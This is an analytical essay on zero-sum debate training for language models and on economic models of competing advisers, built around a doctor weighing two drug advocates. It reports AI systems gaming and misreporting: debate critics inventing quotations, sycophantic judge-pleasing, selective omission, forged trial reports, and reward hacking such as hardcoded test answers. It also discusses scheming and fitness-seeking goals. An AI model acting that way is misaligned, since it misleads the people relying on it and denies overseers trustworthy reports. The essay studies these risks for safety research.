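# Zero-sum training rewards and the learned goals of advocate models

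## How zero-sum debate training works, and what the theory of competing advisers assumes

In debate training, two copies of a language model argue over a question, a judge picks the winner, and one copy's gain in score is the other's loss. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The person doesn't have to find every flaw in an answer, because a second system is rewarded for finding them. Economists had by then spent three decades studying a similar arrangement among humans, in which rival lawyers, lobbyists or sellers supply information to a decision-maker. They found conditions under which advisers with opposed interests together disclose all the relevant evidence, a result that can be called competitive revelation.

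Debate training and the theory of competing advisers both bear on the following case. A doctor has to choose between two drugs and asks two AI advisers, one instructed to argue for drug A and the other for drug B. Both advisers are advocate models, meaning language models that argue for an assigned side, and both run on the same debate-trained model. A published trial found that B did badly in older patients. The doctor is relying on A's advocate to mention it, and on B's advocate to mention any evidence against A. This would be reasonable with human lawyers, because A's lawyer wants A to win. But the advisers' training ended months ago, and nobody is scoring this conversation. Did being rewarded for winning leave the model with anything that works like wanting A to win?

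### Reward, judge and self-play

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, some source gives it a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make similar responses more likely if the score was high. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. There are no such rules for deciding which drug is better, so developers use a judge, either a person or another model, that reads the arguments and decides which side won.

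In self-play, the learner's opponent is a copy of itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the best-known cases, DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The program plays against itself, uses search to find better moves, trains its neural network on the resulting games, and then plays again with the improved network. It starts with no knowledge of good play, and its opponent gets harder to beat at the same rate as it improves. A language model, by contrast, enters debate training with many habits that self-play could overwrite, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human text and has usually had some training as an assistant.

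For a current example of the set-up, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single Google Gemini model on mathematics problems in two roles, with only the prompt to tell them apart. As "Alice" the model writes a solution. As "Bob" it reads Alice's solution and writes a critique. This is the proposer-and-critic form of debate. A weaker model, whose own weights stay fixed, reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice wins. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25; in general she gets r and he gets 1 − r. The total is one rather than zero, but that makes no difference to the game's equilibria, and people call both kinds of reward zero-sum. (Penalties for overlong critiques and malformed output fall on one player without enriching the other, so the real reward departs a little from the ideal.)

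Roughly half of each training batch comes from Alice's turns and half from Bob's, and both halves adjust the same weights. Each update therefore makes the model better both at getting Alice's solutions accepted and at getting them rejected. This process couldn't teach the model to favour Alice as such. By the same reasoning, training can't have given the doctor's advisers a preference for drug A. At most, it could have given them a preference for whichever side they are assigned in the prompt, which is stranger than a drug company's preference for its own product.

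### The 2018 debate game

Irving and colleagues described a game in which two debaters see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge, a human in the original plan, reads everything and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

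The running example is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If the judge had stopped after the second or third statement, she would have decided without a fact that mattered. In both cases, the debater who stood to gain from that fact supplied it.

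"AI Safety via Debate" expects honest play to win because, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar loses to any opponent good enough to point out the lie, and lying should stop winning as both copies improve. The hoped-for result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half, and so on until a single number remains, which the judge checks for primality. The judge can therefore catch a false total without counting the primes. In complexity theory, a judge who can only check a finished answer can solve the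 class of problems called NP, while a judge of an optimally played debate can solve those in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe to be much larger. The paper offers this as an analogy and leaves the question of human judges to experiment.

Their argument also relied on a feature that the doctor's advisers lack. In the 2018 game nobody has to lie, because each debater picks its own answer and may agree with its opponent. An advocate with an assigned side cannot do this. If B is the better drug, A's advocate can win only by making the worse case look better, so it cannot both play honestly and win. Some experimenters after 2018 did assign sides. Kenton and colleagues describe two projects before theirs that trained debaters to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton's group avoided fixed sides, though their critic still earns more whenever the judge rejects the solution, right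 or wrong. An assigned advocate is closer to the economists' lobbyist than to the 2018 debater, so the 2018 argument for honesty applies to it only in part, and the doctor's protection comes from the other advocate.

Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, which used a search program instead of trained debaters. One player claimed the correct label for an image of a handwritten digit, the other claimed a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. The program chose each move by trying options against the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the players chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to its false label in advance. This is decent evidence that honesty has the advantage in this small game under strong play, but it doesn't show what a network learns from thousands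 of wins and losses.

"AI safety via debate" lists several worries about its own proposal, two of which bear on learned goals. First, training might cycle. Both debaters could become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could go back to lying and win for a while. Second, training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. The paper also discusses rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejects this in favor of an adversarial reward because the two could collude on a consistent falsehood.

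In the original plan, debate is a training method, and the deployed system answers questions. Deployment is the use of a model after training, normally with no reward attached to what it writes. The paper states, "At test time it suffices to stop after step 2," meaning that once training is over the model can simply give its answer. The doctor instead reads the arguments themselves and trusts the opposition between the two advisers to bring out what she needs. The relevant theory for that use comes from economics.

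### What economists proved about competing advisers

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all relevant information. In their model the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold evidence but can't fake it. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows what evidence there might be and what the adviser wants. For example, if a buyer knows that test certificates exist and that a single seller would want to show a good one, the buyer treats silence as bad news, and the seller's best course is to disclose. If the decision-maker lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition isn't generally enough to bring out all the information. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition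 can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic skill.

That exception makes the result attractive for AI. The doctor doesn't know which trials exist, so she can't infer much when an adviser says nothing. She also doesn't know what the advisers want, whereas a buyer knows what an ordinary seller wants. If the advisers' interests were opposed, she would avoid both problems. Later economists put the condition more simply by saying that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the truth is, some adviser wants it known.

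That wording comes from Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, who asked when competition can be relied on to help and concluded that its effect is ambiguous in general. Their counterexample involves two drug companies. Each drug works well for a given consumer with probability 0.2. Half the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if the better one is more likely than not to work. Each company can publish full results on its own drug or publish nothing. Each sells to 25% of the market if both stay silent and 34% if both publish. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%. Silence is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and the consumers learn nothing. If each company could also publish results on its competitor's drug, it would do so, and full revelation would become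 an equilibrium.

The general condition, which they call Blackwell-connectedness, is that each adviser can on its own bring about any more informative outcome that all the advisers could produce together. When this condition holds, competing advisers never reveal less than they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. Otherwise, there are some preferences for which collusion would reveal more. The doctor's advisers have a fair chance of meeting the condition because they are copies of one model, and if both can search the same literature, each can cite any trial the other could. If she instead gives each adviser only the file on its own drug, they are in the same position as the drug companies. Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, studied advisers like these, who each see only their own part of the facts and want their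 own option chosen regardless. Truthful reporting is then an equilibrium only under certain starting beliefs, unless the decision-maker commits beforehand to a suitable, possibly randomised, rule for acting on what she hears.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assumed that advisers can provide evidence at no cost and that no adviser can obscure another's evidence with useless messages. The second assumption seems doubtful when fluent language models advise a busy doctor. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) presents a related model in which advisers see their results privately and pass them on as verifiable messages. More competition tended to produce more information in that model too.

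The closest match to a zero-sum reward is the model in Ravindran and Cui's *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020), where two or more parties commission studies to influence a decision-maker and their payoffs always sum to zero. In one example, a politician votes on a climate bill that environmental lobbyists support and corporate lobbyists oppose, whatever the truth about the threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts out 40% confident that the threat is real and votes yes only above 50%. With no studies, the bill never passes. The environmental side could commission a slanted study that always reports a threat when there is one and does so half the time when there isn't. The study would report a threat in 70% of cases, she would then be about 57% confident, and the bill would pass 70% of the time. The corporate side would do better to commission a study that settles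 the question, which would lower the bill's chance of passing to 40%. The environmental side can likewise secure 40% against a silent opponent with such a study. Each side can always guarantee itself what the full truth would give it, and since one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than that in equilibrium. Ravindran and Cui prove that whenever some of the truth stays hidden, one side could use extreme evidence to get more than its full-truth payoff, so such a situation can't be an equilibrium.

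Ravindran and Cui showed that, with two possible states of the world, the truth comes out in every equilibrium if and only if the advisers are not indifferent to what the decision-maker comes to believe. If they are indifferent, full disclosure is still possible, since one adviser can't undo what the other has revealed, but there can also be equilibria in which both say little. Even a weak preference is enough to guarantee disclosure, as long as no other incentive opposes it. However, an adviser whose payoff rises linearly with the decision-maker's confidence counts as indifferent, because a person who updates correctly ends up, on average, as confident as she began. A debater whose reward is its share of a perfectly calibrated judge's votes would be close to indifferent in this sense if it had to choose its studies before seeing their results. An adviser that already holds a favourable trial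 is instead in the position that Milgrom and Roberts described, and gains by showing it. Ravindran and Cui also found that their result can fail when only a narrow range of studies is possible, and zero-sum competition can then reduce what the decision-maker learns.

An adviser without a rival may not help the human at all. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a single AI adviser that sees a string of yes-or-no facts and wants the human to guess "yes" as often as possible, while the human wants to guess correctly. When the facts are independent of one another, the human does no better with the adviser than without it, even though she reasons perfectly and knows the adviser's policy. Yachbes and Tardos contrast this result with work by Collina and co-authors on several AI agents with different misaligned aims, where competition can serve the human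 about as well as a perfectly aligned agent would, provided that her interests are roughly a weighted mixture of theirs. Both models also take the agents' aims as given.

### A score in training and a preference in deployment

These results all assume that each adviser has a preference over the verdict when it decides what to disclose. In the theorems, an adviser picks its evidence to maximise u, its own payoff from the doctor's decision, and the two advisers' payoffs add up to a constant. In debate training, an algorithm uses the judge's reward, r, to push the model's weights towards settings that earned a high r, and the reward is gone once those changes are complete. The fact that r added up to a constant across the two debaters during training doesn't establish that the deployed model has any such u.

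The gap hardly arises with human advocates. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole in which an employer pays two advocates according to the decision alone and does better than with one unbiased investigator. That looks much like a debate reward. But a wage works on someone who already wanted money, and it is still on offer while the advocate is gathering evidence. The doctor's advisers have no such offer. What they do depends on the learned goal, meaning the outcome that the model's behaviour tends to bring about across situations, including ones it never encountered in training.

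A record of won debates is compatible with several learned goals. The main candidates are these:

- A wish to win: the model acts so that the side named in its prompt prevails, whether or not anyone is keeping score.
- Persuasiveness: the model has learned to build a strong case when asked for one, and the verdict itself has no pull on it.
- Judge-pleasing: the model writes what its reader already leans towards or likes to read, whichever drug that happens to help.
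- Ordinary helpfulness: the assistant from before debate training is still there, and it tries to help the doctor choose well, if need be by conceding that the other drug is better.
- Reward-seeking: the model pursues its training score as an end, so its conduct with the doctor turns on whether it takes the conversation to be scored, and by whom.

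## What each possible learned goal does to the evidence a human sees

The doctor can't look inside her advisers to see which goal they learned in training. She has only the evidence they show her, and how much she can learn from it depends on that goal. The drug example below illustrates the differences with invented numbers and Bayes' rule, which revises a probability according to how likely the evidence was under each possibility.

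### The drug example in numbers

Suppose the doctor starts 70% confident that drug A is the better choice for her patient. The chance that a damaging trial report on A exists is 0.06 if A is better and 0.56 if B is. If it exists, B's advocate has it, and only B's advocate can show it to her.

In 1,000 choices like this one, A would be better in 700, and a report would exist in 42 of those. B would be better in the other 300, and a report would exist in 168 of those. A would therefore be better in only 42 of the 210 cases with a report, so a doctor who sees the report should lower the probability that A is better from 70% to 20% and prescribe B.

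How she should interpret silence depends on the disclosure rate, q, which is the chance that an advocate shows evidence it holds that helps its side. If B's advocate always shows the report (q = 1), silence means that no report exists. A is better in 658 of the 790 cases with no report, so silence should raise her confidence in A to 83%. She then prescribes A in those 790 cases and B in the other 210, where she is right 168 times. Overall she is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 70% if she had no advisers and prescribed A every time.

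If B's advocate shows the report only a fraction q of the time, the gain shrinks in proportion. Showing all 210 reports would correct 168 prescriptions and make 42 wrong, a net gain of 126 correct prescriptions per 1,000, so her accuracy is 0.70 + 0.126q. She also learns less from silence. Her confidence in A after silence should be 0.7(1 − 0.06q) / (1 − 0.21q), which is 0.83 at q = 1, 0.76 at q = 0.5 and 0.70 at q = 0. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) analysed this kind of silence, in which an adviser may be hiding something or may have nothing to show. The decision-maker's belief after silence is then an average of her beliefs in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is.

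### Trusting an opposition that isn't there

At q = 0, silence carries no information, so the doctor should stay at 70%. But if she believes the advisers are opposed, she will reason that B's advocate would have spoken up if it had any evidence, and move to 83%. She prescribes A either way, so the mistake doesn't change her accuracy, and she may never notice it.

The mistake matters when she could instead refer the patient to a specialist who would settle the question. Suppose a referral is one fifth as bad as prescribing the wrong drug. She should then refer whenever her chance of being wrong is above 20%. If she is 83% confident when she should be 70% confident, she wrongly skips the referral, and her expected loss is 0.30 of the harm of a wrong prescription instead of 0.20. When B's advocate is silent, she should skip the referral only if q is above about 0.79. An advocate that speaks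 up half the time isn't reliable enough for its silence to replace a referral.

The error also grows with each missing report. Suppose three separate trials could each have produced a report like this one, and B's advocate mentions none of them. A trusting doctor's confidence in A rises from 70% to 83%, then 91%, then 96%, but her real chance of being right about A is still 70%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar process with a single chatbot that generates its examples from the user's own hypothesis. A user who updates correctly but mistakes the examples for independent evidence becomes more confident with each one, yet is no more likely to pick the right hypothesis than before the conversation.

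Legal procedure relies on the same inference from silence. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates a dispute himself with one who hears each party's case. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if an investigating arbitrator would on average be as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator who hears them can place the burden of proof on one of them. The doctor who reads silence as good news for A places that burden on B's advocate. This is a sensible rule if the advocate wants to meet the burden, but it is useless if the advocate doesn't mind losing.

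### An adviser that wants its side to win

Suppose training did leave the advocates with the goal of winning, and the doctor can look up any report she is shown. B's advocate then gains by showing the report, because it lowers her confidence in A from 83% to 20%. So q = 1 and she is right 82.6% of the time, as one would expect from the theorems on competing advisers.

As in Ravindran and Cui's model, B's advocate will disclose the report if it cares even slightly about the doctor's confidence, unless something outweighs that, such as a trained habit of brevity or a reluctance to sound alarming. If it hides the report, it loses 63 percentage points of confidence with a doctor who expects disclosure and 50 with a doctor who expects nothing, so the doctor's expectation makes disclosure somewhat more attractive.

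In the model of Kartik and colleagues, each adviser gets its own separate evidence and, if disclosure is free, discloses exactly what it would have disclosed as the only adviser. The second adviser helps by bringing its own evidence. In the drug example, B's advocate would show the doctor the report even without A's advocate there, because its goal is for B to win.

Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosing evidence has a downside for advisers, the decision-maker can end up worse off with two advisers than with one, even if the two have opposite interests. An adviser with moderately good evidence expects the other's evidence to pull the decision-maker towards the truth anyway, so it has less reason to show its own. When the downside comes from concealing evidence, for example because the adviser risks a penalty or dislikes hiding things, each adviser discloses more when the other does,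 and the decision-maker always gains from a second one. Either could apply to a language model. Pressure to keep answers short would discourage disclosure, while earlier training in honesty might discourage concealment.

An advocate's goal of winning protects the doctor only if each piece of evidence reaches the advocate that gains from it. If A's advocate had received the report instead, the same goal would have led it to hide the report, and the doctor would be back at 70%.

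### An adviser that wants to please

A judge-pleaser detects that the doctor leans towards A and writes in A's favour, even if its prompt tells it to argue for B. It could include the report but mention the trial late in a paragraph that is mostly about A's strengths, or call the results preliminary. The doctor's accuracy is 72.5% if she registers the report one time in five, and 70% if she never does.

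The same adviser would show the report at once to a doctor who was only 20% confident in A, but that doctor would prescribe B even without it. A judge-pleaser therefore discloses evidence most readily when it won't change the decision. Adding a second copy to argue for A doesn't help, because both copies aim to please the same doctor and will tend to agree with her.

Language models have shown this tendency to side with the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models moral and other subjective questions and recorded their answers. Before a debate, they described the judge as someone likely to hold the opposite view and asked each model which side it would rather defend. The models frequently switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge. These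 models had not been trained to debate and could choose their side, while the doctor's advisers are assigned theirs. The experiment is therefore evidence that the tendency exists, but weaker evidence that it would survive an instruction to argue for B.

The doctor might think she is safe as long as the advisers tell her nothing false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea in simulation. In each of 100 rounds, a user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, the chatbot sees two relevant facts and reports one, and the user updates by Bayes' rule. With some probability in each round, the chatbot is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two facts at random. The simulation counts how often the user becomes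 99% confident of the wrong answer.

A chatbot that may invent facts and is sycophantic in every round misleads half of all unsuspecting users. One that can report only true facts misleads fewer, but even if it is sycophantic in just one round in ten, it misleads significantly more users than an impartial chatbot does. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement that put the actual rate of sycophancy at 50–70% across the frontier models of the time. Warning users helps only partly. They notice when a chatbot is very sycophantic and stop learning from it, but a moderately sycophantic one can still mislead them. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more than the inventing one did, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

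The doctor's situation is milder because she asks only once, not in a feedback loop over 100 rounds. But the simulation shows that she could verify every sentence B's advocate wrote and still not learn that it had played down the one trial that mattered.

### An adviser that wants to help

If debate training left the ordinary assistant's goals unchanged, B's advocate would show the report because it bears on the patient's treatment. So q = 1 and the doctor is right 82.6% of the time, the same as when the advocates want to win. But here one adviser would be enough, with no opponent. If A's advocate held the report, a helpful model would probably disclose it too, or at least concede that B looked better. It could also tell the doctor that it had searched for damaging trials and found none, so she wouldn't have to infer anything from silence.

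A helpful adviser might still leave out the trial, for two reasons. First, it filters the evidence through its own judgement of what matters, so it might wrongly dismiss the trial as too small, and no rival is looking for a reason to bring it up. Second, it might decide that the most helpful thing is to give a one-sided case, as the doctor asked, since she has another adviser for the other side. A's advocate would then withhold the report for reasons unrelated to winning, but the doctor couldn't tell this apart from withholding it to win.

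### An adviser that invents reports

In the cases so far, every report has been genuine. But a model that learned from debate to be persuasive has also learned that citing a damaging trial wins arguments, and it may cite one whether or not it exists. For instance, the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained routinely made up direct quotations when its judge was a weakened model.

Suppose B's advocate shows every real report and forges one in half of the cases where there is none. In the 1,000 cases, the doctor sees 210 real reports and 395 forged ones. A is the better drug in 371 of these 605 cases, or 61%. If she knows about the forgery, a report should lower her confidence in A only from 70% to 61%, so she prescribes A anyway, gains nothing from the real reports, and is right 70% of the time. If she trusts what she sees, she prescribes B in all 605 cases and is right only 56% of the time,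 which is worse than having no adviser.

Believing the real reports gains her 126 correct prescriptions in 1,000 cases. If the other 790 cases all had forged reports, believing them would lose her 526. The break-even forgery rate is therefore 126/526, or about 0.24, and above that rate she does best to ignore all reports.

A calculating advocate would aim for exactly this rate if it could fix its policy in advance and the doctor knew the policy. Each report would leave her undecided, and if she chose B whenever she was undecided, she would prescribe it in about 40% of cases instead of 21%. Her accuracy would be 70%, the same as with no adviser. In Yachbes and Tardos's model, a single adviser leaves the human no better off when the facts are independent. They also proved that even when the facts are related, such an adviser can close at most half the gap between the human's unaided score and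 a perfect one.

But *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that language models usually write after seeing the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a disclosure rule that others could verify. Once B's advocate knows that no report exists, forging one can only help B, so an advocate that wants to win won't stop at 0.24. If it always forges, a trusting doctor always prescribes B and is right 30% of the time. A doctor who understands this ignores all the evidence and is right 70% of the time.

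A's advocate could help her by exposing the forgeries only if it had proof that she could check. Without proof, she has one adviser's word against the other's. An advocate that wants A to win would call the report a forgery whether or not it was one, so she learns nothing from its denial.

### What checking adds

Suppose B's advocate always produces a report, real or forged, and the doctor checks a fraction v of these reports. If she ignores the reports she hasn't checked, her accuracy is 0.70 + 0.126v, which is the earlier formula with v in place of the adviser's disclosure rate. If she believes the unchecked reports, her accuracy is 0.30 + 0.526v, and she needs to check more than three quarters of the reports to do as well as a doctor with no advisers.

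Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, tested this with language models. One model, the sender, knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and its prompt gave it a reason to make some of them look better than they were. A second model, the receiver, had to estimate the facts. Half of the facts could be checked, but the receiver could check only two to four when there were 12 facts and three to eight when there were 24. A sender caught in a clear lie was penalized. Mahmud and colleagues then reran one pairing of models under two other sets of rules. With no checking and no penalty for any claim, the sender invented and exaggerated far more, and the receiver's estimates were least accurate. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about anything the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing facts and the estimates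 were most accurate, but the sender started leaving out unfavourable facts.

This comparison used only one pair of models, and the sender had no opponent and no debate training. Not every model invents facts, either. In the main tournament, GPT-4.1 mini made up nothing but left out more than half of the facts, weighted by importance. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the drug example. Checking deters invention but leaves omission, which an adviser with the opposite interest is well placed to correct.

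Having an opponent may reduce the amount of checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate with five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge model. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge's rate of checking fell by tens of percentage points with a critic present. The judge treated the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of a claim to check. If the doctor also checks less because she has two advisers, v falls when she most needs it to be high.

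### The goals side by side

The reward-seeker acts like a model that wants to win if it expects a debate judge, and like a judge-pleaser if it expects a satisfaction rating. If the two expectations are equally likely and the doctor can check reports, q is about 0.5 and she is right 76.3% of the time.

The table shows the results for B's advocate. The last column is for a doctor who assumes her advisers are opposed and believes every report she sees.

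| Learned goal | Shows a real report (q) | Forges one when there is none | Doctor's accuracy if she knows the goal | Accuracy if she trusts the opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to win, reports checkable | 1 | 0 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Wish to win, reports not checkable | 1 | Up to 1 | 70% | As low as 30% |
| Persuasiveness, with a habit of inventing | 1 | 0.5 | 70% | 56% |
| Judge-pleasing, doctor leans to A | Near 0 | 0 | About 70% | About 70%, but she feels 83% sure |
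| Ordinary helpfulness | 1 | 0 | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Reward-seeking, reports checkable | About 0.5 | 0 | 76.3% | 76.3%, but overconfident after silence |

Opposition and helpfulness can therefore both lead to disclosure. But when the doctor can't check the evidence, she learns nothing from an adviser that wants B to win whatever the truth is, and adding an equally partisan adviser for A doesn't change that. She can still learn something from an adviser that shares her aims, and how much depends on how closely it shares them. *Truthful AI Advisors* calculates this for a standard model in which the truth is a number between 0 and 1 and the adviser wants the human's estimate to be too high by some amount. If that amount is zero, the adviser can tell her everything. If it is 0.01, the adviser can credibly distinguish at most seven ranges. At 0.12, it can tell her only whether the number is above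 or below 0.26.

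## The view that training makes a model seek victory for its assigned side

The argument that debate training will make advocates seek victory starts from a general claim about capable learners. Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the 2018 debate proposal, makes this claim in forum comments collected in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*. He thinks it is sensible to describe reinforcement learning as trying to increase reward. Large models also show meta-learning, meaning that training on many tasks gives them procedures for adapting to new tasks on the spot, as well as answers to the old ones. If training pushes reward up and produces procedures that adapt, a strong model should end up with procedures that adapt to push reward up. Irving thinks a model that training has optimised for reward differs only in capability from a model that is itself trying to get reward.

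A weak debater might learn that judges like quotations, but a strong one, trained on thousands of debates about drugs, contracts and prime numbers, would do better to start each debate by working out what will win it. If skill at debate consists of this, the advocate for drug A will look for whatever gets A prescribed.

Irving was responding to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an early 2024 essay that lists debate among the safety techniques that assume a model is motivated by its training signal. The essay rejects that assumption. It argues that reward is a number that controls how strongly each training example changes the weights, and that researchers who write that agents "maximize reward" are repeating an old convention of the field. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar point about an agent that earns reward for picking up trash. The reward strengthens the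 routines the agent uses to recognise trash, go to it and put it away, but the agent need not come to value the reward itself.

This objection counts more against reward-seeking than against a wish to win. An agent rewarded for clearing away trash might well come to aim at a tidy room. A model trained on won debates could likewise come to aim at its side winning, without caring about the score. Irving and his critic disagree about what the update rule produces in a model, but they agree on the rule itself, so the rule is worth writing out for a debate.

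### One set of weights in both seats

The benefit of debate comes from training the model to win. A single debate between two copies of a model gives no particular reason to trust the answer, as the debate researcher Beth Barnes pointed out on the podcast AXRP (2021).

Suppose that in one training debate A's advocate writes the text x₁ and B's advocate writes x₂. The judge gives A's advocate the reward r and B's advocate 1 − r. Let g₁ be the change in the weights that would make the model likelier to write x₁ again when its prompt assigns it drug A, and let g₂ be the change that would make x₂ likelier under the prompt for drug B. (Formally, each g is the gradient of the log-probability of the text.) In policy gradient, the simplest form of reinforcement learning for language models, the update is:

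change in weights ∝ r · g₁ + (1 − r) · g₂

Developers usually subtract an average score from each reward, which makes the updates less noisy and leaves their average direction alone. Here the average is one half, and the update becomes:

change in weights ∝ (r − ½) · (g₁ − g₂)

If r is 0.75, the model becomes slightly more likely to write what A's advocate wrote when arguing for A, and slightly less likely to write what B's advocate wrote when arguing for B. If the judge is evenly split, nothing changes. The critic's description of reward matches the formula, since r only sets the size and sign of the step.

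Neither version contains a term for drug A as such. Suppose a model has a habit of slipping in a sentence favourable to drug A, whatever its prompt says. It does this with probability p, and the sentence moves the judge's score ten points towards A. When the model argues for A, the sentence raises its reward by 0.1, and the average update strengthens the habit by 0.1 × p(1 − p), measured in log-odds. When it argues for B, the sentence lowers its reward by 0.1, and the average update weakens the habit by the same amount, so the total is zero. If the habit is instead to slip in a sentence favourable to whichever drug the prompt assigns, the updates from both sides strengthen it, and the total is 0.2 × p(1 − p).

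The cancellation holds even if one drug is better than the other. Suppose A is plainly better and its advocate wins 80% of debates whatever either side writes. Those wins don't change the model on average, because the average update depends only on how the score varies with the text. However, the cancellation requires the model to argue for each drug equally often. If most updates came from its arguments for A, the habit of favouring A would grow.

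At most, this training can teach a model to pursue victory for whichever side it is assigned. That would be enough for the theorems on competing advisers, since A's advocate would have some payoff u from the doctor's choice and B's advocate would have 1 − u. An advocate for B also lowers its own score if it sides with a judge who leans towards A, so training with assigned sides should weaken this kind of judge-pleasing, while training in which the debaters choose their own answers wouldn't.

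Because the same model argues both sides, its average score over the two seats is one half before and after training, however well it learns to argue. Arguing well therefore can't raise the combined reward of the two copies, so a copy has a reason to argue well only if it cares about the reward for its own seat.

### Why a general goal might beat a collection of tricks

A training update strengthens whatever produced the winning text, which could be a general goal of winning or a set of useful habits. The most careful recent argument for the general goal is *Fitness-Seekers*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Fitness-Seekers* divides the motivations that would do best in training into three families. "Fitness-seekers" pursue reward or something very close to it, such as being selected for use. "Schemers" want something else in the long run and perform well in training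 as a means to it. "Kludges" are combinations of narrower drives that happen to produce high scores together.

A model that seeks victory for its assigned side, a kludge and a schemer can all score equally well, so the argument for the first relies on simplicity. Training reinforces a single goal that applies in every context everywhere, but it reinforces each part of a kludge only where that part is useful. A schemer also has a single goal, but it needs an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "do well here only because it serves my real aim, and stop if it doesn't." The second half of that reasoning never affects the model's behavior in training, so it might fade.

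The toy calculation shows how large the advantage of generality could be. Suppose training covers ten kinds of question, and each kind has its own trick worth ten points with the judge. A general procedure of working out what would persuade the judge is worth ten points on every kind. If the model starts out equally likely to use the procedure or any one of the tricks, the procedure gets ten times as much reinforcement as each trick. But the procedure requires predicting the judge well. A model that predicts judges badly will gain more from the tricks, and this is the capability gap Irving had in mind.

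Variety among judges matters as much as variety among questions. If one judge rewards quotations and another checks them and penalises the invented ones, the effects on a habit of inventing quotations can cancel, as they did for the habit of favouring drug A. But Kenton and colleagues trained their model against a single weaker judge model whose weights never changed. A trick that works once on such a judge keeps working, so the model gains much less from working out what will persuade a particular reader. The case for a general goal of winning is therefore strongest for a capable model that has debated before many different judges, which is not the usual setup in debate experiments.

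Redwood Research calls it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise, partly because developers have techniques that help a well-intentioned model score nearly as well as a fitness-seeker. One is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt openly permits an exploit, so that the model can use it without learning to cheat against its instructions.

### Models that already chase their scores

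*Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* claimed in 2024 that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to produce a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward, but this claim has become harder to maintain. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well: they write the expected answers to test cases directly into their code, train on the test set, and play down problems in their work. It describes this misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) says that reward hacking is increasing as developers scale up reinforcement learning, and that people are finding and fixing the loopholes by hand as they appear.

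When models write expected answers into their code, how much this supports the view depends on why they do it. If past training rewarded the behavior, they may now do it by rote. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* gives an older example, an OpenAI program that steered a boat in circles because training had directly rewarded it for doing so. This explanation doesn't require the program to have wanted a high score. Redwood Research likewise counts rote cheating of this kind as reward hacking but not as fitness-seeking.

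Better evidence would be a model that cheats in ways its training never rewarded, because that suggests it was looking for anything that scores. The growth of reward hacking with scale is ambiguous. It could come from models increasingly looking for whatever scores, or from longer training in which models find more exploits by chance and each one is reinforced. Playing down problems is ambiguous too, because a model that gets little feedback on hard-to-check work may just be bad at it.

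These observations also come from tasks that a model does alone. They make it more plausible that a debate-trained model would pursue a high score, but they don't show that it would seek victory for its assigned side.

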